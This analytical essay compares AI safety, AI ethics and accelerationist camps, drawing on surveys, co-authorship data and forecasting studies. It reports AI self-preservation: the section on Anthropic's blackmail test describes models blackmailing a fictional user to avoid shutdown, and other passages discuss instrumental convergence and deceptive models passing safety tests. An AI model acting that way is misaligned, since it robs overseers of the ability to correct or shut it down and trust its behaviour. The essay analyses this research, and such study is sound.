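The catastrophic-risk camp is trying to predict something that has never happened, so it relies heavily on theory. MIRI compares superintelligence to Stockfish, the top chess program. Someone playing against Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be almost certain that it will win. MIRI likewise does not claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. It also denies that ignorance of the details makes a good outcome as likely as a bad one. A lottery ticket must either win or lose, but its chance of winning is not 50%. One weakness of the chess comparison is that people are confident about Stockfish partly because it has won so many games, and superintelligence has no such record.

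Members of the catastrophic-risk camp often state their conclusions as probabilities. MIRI quotes Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and elsewhere putting the risk above 50%. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, gave a range of 10% to 90%. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, quotes an Anthropic employee who thinks the risk is above 10% within the next decade. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics in the ethics camp object that no evidence supports such numbers. The catastrophic-risk camp can reply that governments have to act on some estimate, and that ignoring a risk amounts to treating it as close to zero. That is a good reason to make estimates but not to trust any particular one, and even forecasters who study each other's arguments can still disagree widely.

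Some safety researchers share the critics' worry. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey of 17 prominent safety experts, from about 2024, on what their field was doing wrong. They mainly complained that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular.

The ethics camp starts with harm that has already happened and the people it happened to. *Towards truly community-centered research*, DAIR's illustrated version of its research philosophy, has seven themes, each with questions for researchers to ask themselves, including "Whose expertise do we trust?" DAIR wants people with "firsthand experience of technology's harms" to lead research on technology and ethics. It counts workers who record overtime violations and patients who document a chronic illness online as researchers. It criticises university researchers who "parachute" into a community,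 take its knowledge and keep the credit.

Data Workers' Inquiry puts this into practice by having data workers tell their own stories as research. Its founder had studied such workers before but saw no improvement in their conditions as a result. An essay from the Social Science Research Council states the general principle that closeness to harm is "a form of expertise" because the people nearest to a problem can identify it first.

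People directly affected by a technology often know things about it before researchers do. A content moderator knows which images appeared on the screen and what the job paid long before an economist collects the figures. Testimony is less useful for finding causes or measuring how common a problem is. An applicant rejected by hiring software usually can't see how it treated other applicants, so proving discrimination takes records from many cases. The ethics camp also uses this kind of statistical evidence, including in its early work on facial recognition.

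Accelerationists prefer to build something and see whether people want it. Andreessen quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that science is "the belief in the ignorance of experts". His list of enemies includes the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", and he accuses those who hold it of "playing God with everyone else's lives" while facing no consequences. Fortune (2023) remarked that this passage should amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley over the previous couple of decades. A professor with a bad theory may keep the job, while a company that misjudges its customers loses money. Andreessen objects to experts whom no market can correct, but not to all expertise, since he relies on economists such as Nordhaus and Ricardo.

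Sales are good evidence that buyers want a product, but poor evidence of its effects on other people or of harm that takes years to appear.

DAIR and Andreessen both distrust credentials and value local knowledge, and both think that distant experts do damage because they don't suffer the consequences of their mistakes. But Andreessen looks for local knowledge among buyers, sellers and builders, while DAIR looks for it among people whom a technology has harmed, many of whom never bought it.

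Each standard also makes its own camp's main concern easier to see. Nobody can testify about an extinction that hasn't happened, and extinction would leave no customers to reject the product that caused it, so anyone who accepts only testimony or sales as evidence won't find good evidence of the danger MIRI warns about in time. Relying on theory has the opposite fault, because people can go on believing a persuasive argument for decades without finding a fact that would refute it. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers accuse the ethics camp of dismissing future AI without sound arguments, while ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of ignoring expertise on present harms.

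### How the camps read a blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic and outside researchers tested AI models from several companies in invented workplaces and reported the results in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. Although the models had only harmless business instructions, some tried to blackmail a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use and considered the exact scenarios unlikely. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, who tried hundreds of prompts to get Claude to attempt blackmail. Lynch was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model.

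The catastrophic-risk camp sees the result as an early warning. Theorists had predicted that a system pursuing a goal would resist being switched off, and here models did so without anyone telling them to. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that artificial tests are useful because they show what a model can do and under what conditions, rather than what it usually does. The essay suggests measuring how long people take to get a model to behave badly, which would give some idea of how likely the behaviour is.

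But MIRI also believes that a dangerous superintelligence would pass such tests, so critics may suspect that no result could count against the theory. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model fails the test 20% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. A failure raises the chance that the model is dangerous to 80%, while a pass lowers it only to about 46%. These figures are invented, but they show that a pass can be evidence of safety and still reasonably count for much less than a failure.

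Passing a test must still be some evidence of safety. If dangerous and safe models were equally likely to pass, they would also be equally likely to fail, so a failure would not be evidence of danger. MIRI can avoid this problem by treating today's models differently from a superintelligence. It says the first AIs to attempt deception are bad at it, so tests can still catch them. Good results from today's models should then reassure people a little about those models, but not about much more capable ones.

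People in the ethics camp would probably begin by pointing out that nobody was hurt. They would also notice that the company reporting the danger sells one of the models. DAIR wants researchers to study technology's decision-makers, and the test gives them a reason to. A model can blackmail someone only if it has damaging private information, so they might ask why any employer would give software access to such information about its staff. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticizes Anthropic more broadly, though not over this test, in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says the company has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

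Many accelerationists think the test was staged for effect. David Sacks discussed it on television in April 2026, and Fox Business' accompanying article, *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, emphasised that the environments were simulated. By Andreessen's standard, the relevant evidence is that millions of customers use these models and would stop paying for assistants that threatened them. That is a fair point about current products, but it is weak evidence about models that will work with less supervision.

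Willison (2026) published a quotation that makes all of this harder to judge. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to affect people who had never thought about the risk. That motive does not change what the models did, but it is a reason to ask which less dramatic results the researchers left out and how the hundreds of earlier prompts turned out. A public record of misbehaviour in ordinary use would persuade all three camps more than another staged test would.

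### Regulators, communities and customers

MIRI wants international control of advanced AI. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* argues that oversight by one country and a few close allies would not be enough. Under MIRI's plan, governments would track the hardware needed for advanced AI, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on a chain of command for shutting it down.

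Oldenburg and Papyshev call this approach technocratic, but MIRI distrusts most of the available experts. It doubts that even a well-funded emergency programme could find a safe design, because many people have strong incentives to exaggerate how promising their own ideas are. Whoever ran the programme would need enough expertise to recognise the few people worth listening to, and enough independence to reject every proposal if necessary. "There just aren't enough experts in that class right now," MIRI writes. Lifting the ban on superintelligence would raise the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide which scientists' agreement was enough.

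Scientists also have no special authority to say how much risk is worth taking. Suppose they all agreed that building a superintelligence carried a 1% risk of extinction and would probably cure most diseases. A dying patient might accept that risk, while a healthy parent of young children might not. Scientists can tell both of them how large the risk is, but someone still has to decide for everyone whether to take it.

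Members of the catastrophic-risk camp disagree about how far to involve the public in that choice. MIRI's *Take Action* asks ordinary people to pressure their leaders. Transformer describes this as a sharp change for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose circle had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction. In March 2026, Soares spoke at a San Francisco protest against the AI race, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Leicht opposes this strategy in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He told Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else. He thinks the camp's greatest strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both.

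Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing outreach at the advocacy group Humans First, called this attitude "anti-politics". McCoy wants campaigners to build campaigns around the people most affected by AI, because they will fight hardest. A reader of Transformer replied that extinction would affect everyone equally, so the principle gives no group priority. Both arguments are reasonable, since McCoy is explaining who will campaign, while the reader is asking who has the strongest claim to protection.

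Campaigners also argue about whether to trust researchers inside AI companies, who can study unreleased models but depend on the companies for their pay. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US warns against letting the industry control the story, as he says oil companies once did on climate change.

DAIR would give affected communities a share in every stage of a project, from choosing the problem to publishing the results, and would pay them for the work. They could also refuse the technology altogether. One person can refuse to use a chatbot without stopping the neighbours from using it, but residents have to decide together about face-recognition cameras on their street, because nobody can walk past and opt out. Some residents may want the cameras. A community's right to refuse is therefore partly a right to overrule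 its own members, which requires a fair way to settle who belongs and who speaks for them. DAIR raises part of this problem itself when it asks researchers whom they cannot reach and whether a shared identity hides differences in power, such as those between classes.

Supporters of participation also differ on what it is for. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) brought people from minoritised communities into discussions about AI design and put them in contact with policymakers. The participants called the process substantive and wanted it to continue, but their approval is not evidence that any system or law changed. This kind of consultation could satisfy people who want better AI, but people who think a system should not exist would want the power to stop it.

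Andreessen would leave decisions to entrepreneurs and their customers. He borrows the economist Thomas Sowell's idea of a "constrained vision", which he understands as accepting people as they are, testing ideas in practice and letting individuals choose. This avoids having to find one authority wise enough to choose for everybody. However, an employee whose boss buys monitoring software has not meaningfully chosen it. Accelerationists who hold office have also become more comfortable with official expertise. By April 2026, Sacks was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the kind of unelected body that a consistent follower of Andreessen ought to distrust.

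### The gap between safety and ethics researchers

If the camps have such different standards, their researchers may tend to work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people in AI safety and people in AI ethics write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9.5% both.

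They then linked the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers into a network based on who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. The overall figure is higher because it counts each collaboration between the fields once, while the separate figures each count it again. The separation is large, since about half of the collaborations would have been within one field if people had paired up at random.

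The treatment of people who work on both subjects makes the finding less clear. Just over half of the authors in the network (2,328) had a mixed record, but the three percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration counted was within safety, within ethics, or between the two. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Leaving them out would remove many of the people who connect the two fields.

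To find who connects the two fields, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88%. Their abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. They also shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random to see what the same network would look like if the fields made no difference.

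| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that include the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that include the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few people do connect the two fields, but the result is almost the same when the labels are shuffled. Most academic networks have a few very prolific authors, and many chains pass through them whatever the subject. The claim that the connection is unusually fragile is therefore weaker than the finding about collaboration. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a field rose only from 83.1% to 85.8%.

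The last row of the table is better evidence of a gap, but the ethics field seems to be loosely connected internally as well as distant from safety. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be that close to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher.

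The fields in the study are also much broader than the camps. Its safety terms include "robustness" and "interpretability", and its ethics terms include "deepfakes" and "copyright", so many of these authors may have no opinion about extinction or about DAIR. A study of conference papers also leaves out blog posts, company reports and community research, which are important to one camp or the other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that AI companies increasingly do safety research, and some of that work never reaches a conference.

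### Different beliefs or different departments?

Early in their paper, Roytburg and Miller attribute the gap to deep disagreements about risk, evidence and moral priorities. They conclude, however, that the barriers are probably more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields study overlapping subjects. Researchers in both fields, for example, want to understand how opaque systems work and to make sure people can supervise them.

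Ordinary academic life could produce much of the separation. The two fields draw on different disciplines. Bristow and colleagues list critical theory and the social study of science among those for ethics, and control theory among those for safety. Researchers usually write papers with colleagues from their own department or conference. The two fields also depend on different funders. The MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR $800,000 in 2025, according to the foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, but it is not the main funder of the catastrophic-risk camp. Roytburg and Miller did not compare the two fields with two uncontroversial branches of computer science, whose specialists might be just as separate.

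But departments also teach people what to accept as evidence. An anthropologist learns to treat an interview as data, while an engineer learns to look for problems precise enough to test. Roytburg and Miller write that engineers often complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. That complaint is partly about training and partly about whether a technical fix can supply justice. Years in a department may turn a working habit into a conviction, but people may also choose a department because they already hold that conviction.

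The co-authorship data cannot separate these causes, but a funder could learn more by paying for joint projects. If money and separate departments are the main barrier, safety and ethics researchers should start publishing together once someone pays them to. If the projects kept failing because the researchers disagreed about what counts as a result, or about whether the community could cancel the work, different beliefs would be the better explanation. The two groups already have methods to share. Tools for examining a model's inner workings could help with audits for bias, and community participation could help safety researchers decide whose values a model should follow.

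## Are these deep-core beliefs, or disagreements about facts?

A campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence and an investor who wants to build it quickly may have different values, or they may have the same values and different forecasts. Better evidence could resolve a disagreement about forecasts, but it helps much less when people disagree about what matters and have to bargain or try to outvote each other.

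### Three tests for a deep-core belief

Sabatier and Weible's definition suggests three tests:

1. The belief spans policy fields. Someone who trusts markets to run schools, farms and software companies has a more general belief than someone who trusts them only with software.
2. It concerns values or the basic nature of people and the world. "Liberty matters more than equality" qualifies, but "this model can write computer viruses" does not.
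3. It survives contrary evidence. People reinterpret the evidence or treat it as an exception, and keep the belief.

A deep-core belief should pass all three tests. Many people hold on to a forecast for years, so persistence alone doesn't show that a belief is deep-core. A belief about AI can't span policy fields, because it concerns only one of them. Each of the camps' four commitments therefore needs to be tested in its general form, such as "new technology usually improves life", separately from its AI-specific form.

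General views of technology span policy fields. Andreessen is optimistic about nuclear power and vaccines as well as AI, and DAIR applies its view that technology is never neutral to hiring software as well as chatbots. But neither view is purely a matter of values. Whether technology has solved the problems it created is partly a historical question, which people could examine one problem at a time. A group's view of AI can also differ from its view of technology in general. MIRI, for example, is generally optimistic about technology but makes an exception for superintelligence.

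**Markets and the state.** Trust in markets applies to everything from water to schools, and it includes a view of how selfish people behave. People can hold it and still make exceptions, as some conservatives do when they accept rules on water pollution. The belief that AI companies in a race will take too much risk is narrower. It follows from ordinary economics and an estimate of the damage AI could do, so a lower estimate would weaken it.

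Ingold, Wiget and colleagues (2023), in *New issues on the agenda*, describe how a person's general beliefs should shape narrower ones. For example, a person who values market freedom will want climate policy to respect it, and so will prefer voluntary measures to mandatory ones. They expect these links to be weaker in new policy fields. If that is true of AI, a person's general politics will be a poor guide to their views on licensing.

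Beliefs about **whose welfare counts** are the clearest case of deep-core beliefs. Longtermists give weight to future people when they think about pandemics and asteroids as well as AI, and no observation could show that someone born in the year 3000 matters less than someone alive now, though an argument might still change a longtermist's mind. By contrast, the belief that AI is the most urgent threat to humanity depends on how likely a disaster is and whether anyone can prevent it.

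**Whose knowledge counts.** Beliefs about who should decide are mostly about values, and people apply them to hospitals and planning disputes as well as software. Standards of evidence are also very general, and they may be unusually hard to change because people use them to judge any evidence against them. For example, a long theoretical argument won't persuade someone to stop distrusting such arguments. But what a blackmail test proves about today's models is a narrow question, and a person could change their mind about it after seeing the researchers' earlier prompts.

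Three of the commitments pass reasonably well as deep-core beliefs in their general forms, and technological optimism is a borderline case, but none of them passes when it is narrowed to a claim about AI.

### Where Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith put them

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith published a table of belief tiers in their 1993 book *Policy Change and Learning* and a revised version in a 1999 chapter. Both versions differ from the 2007 list.

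| Commitment | 1993 and 1999 tables | 2007 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Technological optimism | Policy core, as part of society's ability to solve the problem | Not named in the deep core |
| Markets against government | Policy core | Deep core |
| Whose welfare counts | Deep core, with future generations among those whose welfare people must weigh | Deep core |
| Public, experts or elected officials | Policy core | Deep core, as who should take part in decisions |

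The older tables treat technological optimism as a judgement about one field. On that reading, a person can be optimistic about medicine and pessimistic about AI without contradiction, as many safety advocates are. Placing optimism in the policy core also makes the disagreement more important for alliances, since coalitions form around policy core beliefs.

Longtermism is the strongest candidate for the deep core, since the tables mention future generations there. But the policy core also covers whose welfare counts, so a longtermist who thinks AI poses no special danger to future generations might prioritize today's workers when writing AI rules.

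Beliefs about markets and participation moved from the policy core to the deep core between 1999 and 2007, but this reclassification didn't change anyone's convictions. Sabatier and Weible were describing the general preference, while the earlier tables mostly covered how it applied to one field. A belief's place in a table is therefore weak evidence of how firmly people hold it, and researchers need some way to measure that firmness directly.

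### How researchers measure the deep core

The simplest way to measure deep-core beliefs is to ask people where they stand between left and right. This works fairly well for taxes and welfare, but it would put Andreessen and Steve Bannon close together and miss their quarrel over technology companies. In *Cultural Theory and the Measurement of Deep Core Beliefs*, Ripberger, Gupta and colleagues (2014) complained that researchers had defined and measured the deep core to suit each study, which makes the results hard to compare. They wanted a standard measure with several dimensions that would work in almost any policy field and with more than one research technique.

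They proposed cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed. It classifies outlooks on two dimensions. "Group" is how strongly people feel bound to others, and "grid" is how far rules and ranks should govern what they do. The combinations produce four worldviews:

| | Weak group ties | Strong group ties |
|---|---|---|
| **Few fixed rules and ranks** | Individualism: people should be free to compete and make their own deals | Egalitarianism: people should decide together as equals |
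| **Many fixed rules and ranks** | Fatalism: outsiders control most of what happens | Hierarchism: everyone has a place, and qualified authorities should lead |

Survey researchers usually ask how far people agree with statements typical of each worldview, so each respondent gets four scores instead of one label. Ripberger and colleagues concluded that cultural theory met all their criteria. A companion paper, *Belief System Continuity and Change in Policy Advocacy Coalitions* (Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues, 2014), argued that the theory could also specify the core beliefs that hold coalitions together and help explain why those beliefs resist change. The same four researchers wrote both papers, and one of them helped create the ACF, so other people's tests of the measure are especially useful.

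Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues tried it in Arkansas and Seoul. The scales were generally reliable, but in Seoul the answers about hierarchism were inconsistent with one another. A researcher comparing American and Korean views on an AI treaty would have to be careful with that scale. This is a problem because support for official authority is much of what such a study would need to measure.

Accelerationists sound like individualists and DAIR sounds egalitarian, but the catastrophic-risk camp is harder to place. MIRI's plan for inspectors and an international chain of command looks hierarchical, yet the camp has partly libertarian origins. If its members scored high on individualism and low on hierarchism, that would be good evidence that they want state control because of what they expect AI to do, not because they like authority.

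For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed American adults, as well as students on an online computer science master's programme. Individualism, egalitarianism, a general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology were all important influences on attitudes to AI. The benefits people expected from AI affected their support for using it, but not their support for governing it. General convictions therefore shape opinions on AI among people who have probably not thought about it much. Professional campaigners, who have studied the arguments for years, may rely less on such convictions.

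Campaigners also work for organisations, and personality surveys can't measure an organisation's beliefs. Miller (2024), in *Bona Fide and Sincerely-Held*, looked for deep-core beliefs in what organisations write by studying several hundred requests from religious colleges for exemptions from Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education. Using moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity, Miller concluded that the language did reflect beliefs the colleges already held. The same method would suit the AI industry's letters to the White House, but companies asking for lighter rules have reasons to sound patriotic whatever they believe, just as colleges asking for a religious exemption have every reason to sound religious.

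### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The rival explanation is that the camps disagree mainly about what AI will do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested this in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and looked closely at what might change their minds.

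The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

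They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

After two months of argument, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The estimates had moved only slightly, and little of that change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

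Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem either. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked the participants to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change someone's forecast. The best shared question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

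At least half of each group had some question that was more useful to them personally, but even that question was only modestly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some very reassuring event. That person's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, a comparable event would raise the estimate to about 3.4%, and its absence would lower it to 0.4%. Both people would be responding sensibly to the news, but they would still disagree.

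The concerned participants cared most about news of progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and AI systems that had tried to seize power. Neither group cared much about popular subjects such as AI's effect on the economy.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the concerned group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. They differed most over speed. The typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450.

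These are all disagreements about facts, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that they often rested on more general differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to die out quickly from any cause. The concerned participants tended to start from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large, less intelligent animals. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps.

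The belief that the world usually changes slowly applies to wars, economies and epidemics as well as AI. It concerns the nature of things, and in this case it survived eight weeks of skilled argument against it. By the three tests it is a good candidate for the deep core, although it involves no moral value and is not in the framework's tables. Forecasts and deep-core beliefs are therefore not always rival explanations, since the belief can produce the forecast. Superforecasters may also assume slow change because that assumption has served them well. Looking up how often something has happened before is a good way to predict most events, though not necessarily unprecedented ones.

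The study covered 22 people, whom the organisers had picked because they disagreed strongly, and it was not designed to represent the ethics or accelerationist camps. Several sceptics were also worried about AI. One thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". That participant and a MIRI researcher could perhaps support the same law even if they never agreed on the probability.

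### What podcast guests and experts disagree about

Public arguments suggest something similar. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and early 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into claims and sort the claims by type. They then compared optimists with pessimists on the same subject and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two people settled their other differences.

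| Type of claim | Extinction: root disagreements | Extinction: all claims | Jobs: root disagreements | Jobs: all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How causes produce effects | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The two columns for each subject would match if guests disagreed equally about every type of claim. They disagreed much more than expected about causes and forecasts, and less about values or the present state of the world.

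The pattern was different for AI companions, where values made up about a third of the disagreements. That was more than their share of the claims, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes AI companions, argued that they measurably reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements but thought contact with real people was better.

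One objection is that people seldom state their values on a podcast. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer claims that speakers left unstated, including more than 40% of the value judgements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196. But a reviewer can confirm that an inferred value would explain an argument without knowing whether the speaker holds it.

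A more serious limitation for the AI camps is that the researchers compared people on one subject at a time. Much of the quarrel between the ethics and catastrophic-risk camps is about which subject deserves attention. The method would not detect a disagreement between two guests who agree about how AI causes job losses and how it might cause extinction, but disagree about which problem a government should tackle first.

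Sorting claims by type also does not separate shallow beliefs from deep ones. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the danger is exaggerated, told Fridman that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Koçak and colleagues classify this as a claim of fact, but it is also a fair summary of technological optimism. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, replies in effect that extinction leaves no second chance. Both men think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether the past is a useful guide.

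*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar division among 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and others as an agent that people might not be able to control. Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from ignorance of the other side's case, although the superforecasters who spent 80 hours on it were not persuaded. The lack of familiarity could also be a result of the lack of worry, since people who don't take the subject seriously may not learn its terms.

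The camps disagree about more than probabilities. Bristow and colleagues describe a difference in values and another over how much control people have. The stereotypical ethics researcher believes developers can largely choose what they build and should answer for it, while the stereotypical safety researcher thinks competition between companies and countries leaves them much less choice. The belief that competition limits choice could equally apply to oil companies or arms makers, so it may be another general conviction that helps to separate the camps.

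### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 predict very different futures for AI. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others describe AI that automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, because businesses and public services take a long time to adopt new tools.

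In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they tried and, to their surprise, failed to find a strong disagreement about the next few years. That November the two teams and Carlini published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, listing 11 points of agreement.

The two teams' central agreement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Both accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would stop being normal if it arrived within the next decade. They also agree that AI might master most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

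The remaining disagreement is mostly about causes. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think that progress will speed up dramatically once AI can do AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, which no laboratory can speed up. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The teams nevertheless agree on many policies. They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, with better protection for whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for companies secretly making very rapid progress. They also think that nobody should give today's AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that researchers have not yet solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend. In the ACF's terms, they agree on many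 secondary beliefs and some of the policy core.

Their wider outlooks still differ. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has one section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027* and another on why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. All five forecasters were also willing to spend months on a joint document, and none is an accelerationist who opposes audits on principle.

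### Who has changed their mind?

If the camps disagree mainly about facts, fast progress in AI should have changed people's minds. The best-documented changes are in forecasts. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's was 2030, Lifland's 2035 and Larsen's 2033. Asterisk attributes the change to events since publication and a better forecasting model. Two to four years is a large revision in seven months, and it made their outlook less dramatic than their own scenario. But all three still thought that solving alignment was extremely important for strong AGI, so they expected the danger later but still believed in it.

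According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This commitment is useful but imprecise, because an assistant that handles most errands but occasionally books a flight to the wrong city could count as a success or a failure.

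The most visible change in 2026 came when the Trump administration began asking to test advanced models before release. Some of its members may have become more worried about AI. They could also have kept all their general beliefs about markets and national strength, and concluded that untested models threatened national strength. In Sabatier's ordering of beliefs, a new policy or strategy is weak evidence that someone's deep-core beliefs have changed. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, turned to mass persuasion without changing their minds about the danger.

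AI's behaviour has given legislators new arguments, such as the hacking incidents that Jacobs cited for the SAFE AI Act, though she may have wanted regulation already. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project dismissed theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them, and these incidents are close to that kind of evidence. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would directly test whether the sceptics have changed their minds.

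## Do deep-core differences prevent alliances in other policy fields?

People who never change their minds can still work together. The advocacy coalition framework predicts that they will ally when they share policy-core beliefs, and that deep-core beliefs matter mainly by shaping policy-core ones. If so, once we know what two groups think about wolves, for example, learning their views on liberty or equality should do little more to help us predict whether they will cooperate on wolf policy.

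The theory therefore implies only that people with opposed deep-core beliefs will ally with each other less often, because many of them will also reach opposed policy-core beliefs. The claim that a deep-core conflict rules out an alliance is stronger and needs its own evidence. Researchers have studied this question most closely in environmental policy and, more recently, in disputes about gender.

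### Hunters and conservationists in Sweden

Swedes disagree sharply about how many wolves, bears, lynx, wolverines and golden eagles their country should have. Conservationists see these animals as a natural part of Swedish wildlife, as does most of the public, especially in the cities. Many hunters and reindeer herders in the north see the animals as a serious problem.

Simon Matti and Annica Sandström found in 2011 that organisations in this dispute over carnivore policy coordinate with those that share their beliefs. Their 2013 paper, *The Defining Elements of Advocacy Coalitions*, tested which beliefs matter. Perceived agreement predicted coordination better than perceived influence did, so people were not simply seeking influential partners. Normative policy-core beliefs, meaning views about what the policy ought to value, were particularly useful in explaining coordination. Deep-core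 beliefs seemed to have no effect on the structure of the coalitions.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that allies need the same deep-core beliefs. But it comes from one dispute in one country. Failing to find an effect is also weaker evidence than finding one, because deep-core beliefs are hard to measure and a poor measure could hide a real influence. The direction of causation is uncertain too, since groups that work together may come to agree, or to think that they agree. Kammerer and Ingold (2025) call this a "chicken and egg" problem in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*.

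### The American climate debate of 2007 and 2008

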